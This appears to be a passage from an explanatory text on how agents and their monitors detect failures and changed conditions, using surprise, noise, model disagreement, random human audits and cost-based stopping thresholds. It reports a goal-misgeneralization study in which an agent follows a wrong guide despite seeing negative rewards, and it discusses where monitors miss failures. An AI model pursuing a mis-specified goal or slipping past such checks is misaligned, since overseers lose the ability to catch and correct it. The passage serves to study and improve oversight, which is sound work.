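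An agent may observe its rewards without using them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order while an expert showed the way. They then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the bot and collected negative rewards, even though it could observe them. Adding a reward prediction to such an agent would expose the failure only if another part of the system compared the prediction with the actual reward and could intervene.

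If no automatic measure of success is trustworthy, people can check a random sample of runs. If they check one run in 20, they will find the first failure after an average of 20 runs for a policy that always fails, and 80 runs for one that fails a quarter of the time. Random checks are slow, but unlike prediction errors, they work when the machine and its monitor use the same wrong definition of the goal.

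### Noise that no model can predict

Some events remain surprising however much an agent learns, because no model could predict them from the information available to it. This unpredictable variation is called irreducible noise. If a drone can't sense gusts before they arrive, even a perfect model of its flight will be wrong by the size of each gust.

On average, the squared error of a prediction has two parts:

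average squared error = noise variance + average squared error of the model itself

More training can reduce the prediction errors that come from a flawed model, but not those that come from random variation. Suppose a drone's sideways position varies unpredictably by a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres per step indoors and 2 centimetres in wind, and an alarm goes off whenever the prediction is wrong by more than 1 centimetre. With normally distributed errors and a perfect model, the alarm goes off on about 5 per cent of steps indoors and 62 per cent in wind. The drone may still be on course in wind if the gusts cancel out over time.

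Agents that seek out prediction errors show the problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for encountering things they couldn't predict, which helped them explore. They then put a television in a simulated maze and let the agents change the channel at random. The television supplied endless prediction errors, and the agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

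One remedy is to subtract the average surprise expected under the model from the surprise of each outcome. Every roll of a fair 100-sided die has a surprise of 6.6 bits, and so does a failure by a routine that works 99 per cent of the time. The die's average surprise is also 6.6 bits, so subtracting it leaves zero and no roll triggers a warning. The routine's average is only 0.08 bits, so its failure still triggers one.

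This correction can miss a change. A model that gives heads and tails equal probability has a surprise of exactly 1 bit on every toss, even after someone swaps the coin for one with two heads. To detect the swap, the monitor has to calculate how well a different coin would explain the whole run, as in the changepoint calculations.

Noise slows detection even when a monitor accounts for it correctly. Suppose a fault pushes the drone 1 centimetre off course at each step. That shift is two standard deviations of the noise indoors but only half of one in wind. According to SAS's run-length table, a cumulative sum with a threshold of 5 would take about 4 steps to detect the fault indoors and about 38 in wind.

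Measuring disagreement among models avoids some of these difficulties. Suppose each model learns the average effect of the wind from its own set of n observations. Their predictions will differ with a variance of about 4/n, which is 1 after four observations and 0.04 after 100. The gusts continue, but they stop causing alarms because the models' estimates of the average converge. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) demonstrated the difference with images of handwritten digits. When the next digit was random, prediction error stayed high throughout training, while disagreement fell almost to zero.

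Disagreement therefore helps to distinguish noise from a lack of data. In a wind that the drone has never flown in, the models will disagree at first because they lack data. But an alarm based on disagreement can miss something new if the models learned from similar data and are all confidently wrong about it. It will also miss a change in the effect of a familiar action, as with the lander's weakened engine, because the models will still agree.

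Disagreement between models also does not show whether an unfamiliar event matters. A robot's models might make very different predictions about where a passing dog will go next while the robot's own path is clear. The robot's uncertainty about the dog is justified, but it should still keep moving. To determine this, it has to compare the value of continuing with the value of stopping.

### Weighing false alarms against missed changes

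How much evidence an agent should demand before it stops depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the routine no longer fits, F the cost of stopping when nothing has changed, and M the cost of carrying on when something has. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

The earlier routine succeeds 80 per cent of the time before a change and 20 per cent after it, with a hazard rate of 0.02. If the first five trials all fail, the probability that a change has occurred rises to 7.5, 29, 64, 88 and then 97 per cent. The table shows when the agent should stop using the routine.

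| Cost of a false alarm (minutes) | Cost of a missed change (minutes) | Stop when the probability exceeds | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 10% | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 3 |
| 18 | 2 | 90% | 5 |

Suppose stopping by mistake wastes 2 minutes and carrying on by mistake wastes 18. After one failure, the expected loss from carrying on is 0.075 × 18, or about 1.4 minutes. The expected loss from stopping is 0.925 × 2, or about 1.9 minutes, so the agent should continue. After a second failure, the expected loss is about 5.3 minutes from carrying on and about 1.4 from stopping, so it should stop. This comparison treats each decision as final. If the agent can safely try once more, delaying the decision may be better than either, because the next outcome will give it more information.

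False alarms can also make later misses more likely, because people learn to dismiss alarms. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* models doctors' dismissals of a medical alert with the same repetition rule as Miller and colleagues. With a learning rate of 0.05, one of three that the study uses, 20 dismissals in a row would raise the strength of the habit from zero to 0.64. In the model, the doctor is then more likely to dismiss the next alert, even if it is correct. A designer who counts only the minutes lost to each false alarm will therefore set the alarm threshold too low.

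The calculation is different when the agent can't tell from outcomes that its goal has changed, as when a manager wants parcels at a different dock. The probability of success is then the same whether or not the goal has changed, so outcomes provide no evidence either way. But the probability that the goal has changed still grows with each attempt. At a hazard rate of 0.02, it reaches 9.6 per cent after five attempts and 11.4 per cent after six. With losses of 2 and 18 minutes, the agent should stop after the sixth attempt and ask whether the goal is still the same, even if all six went as it predicted.
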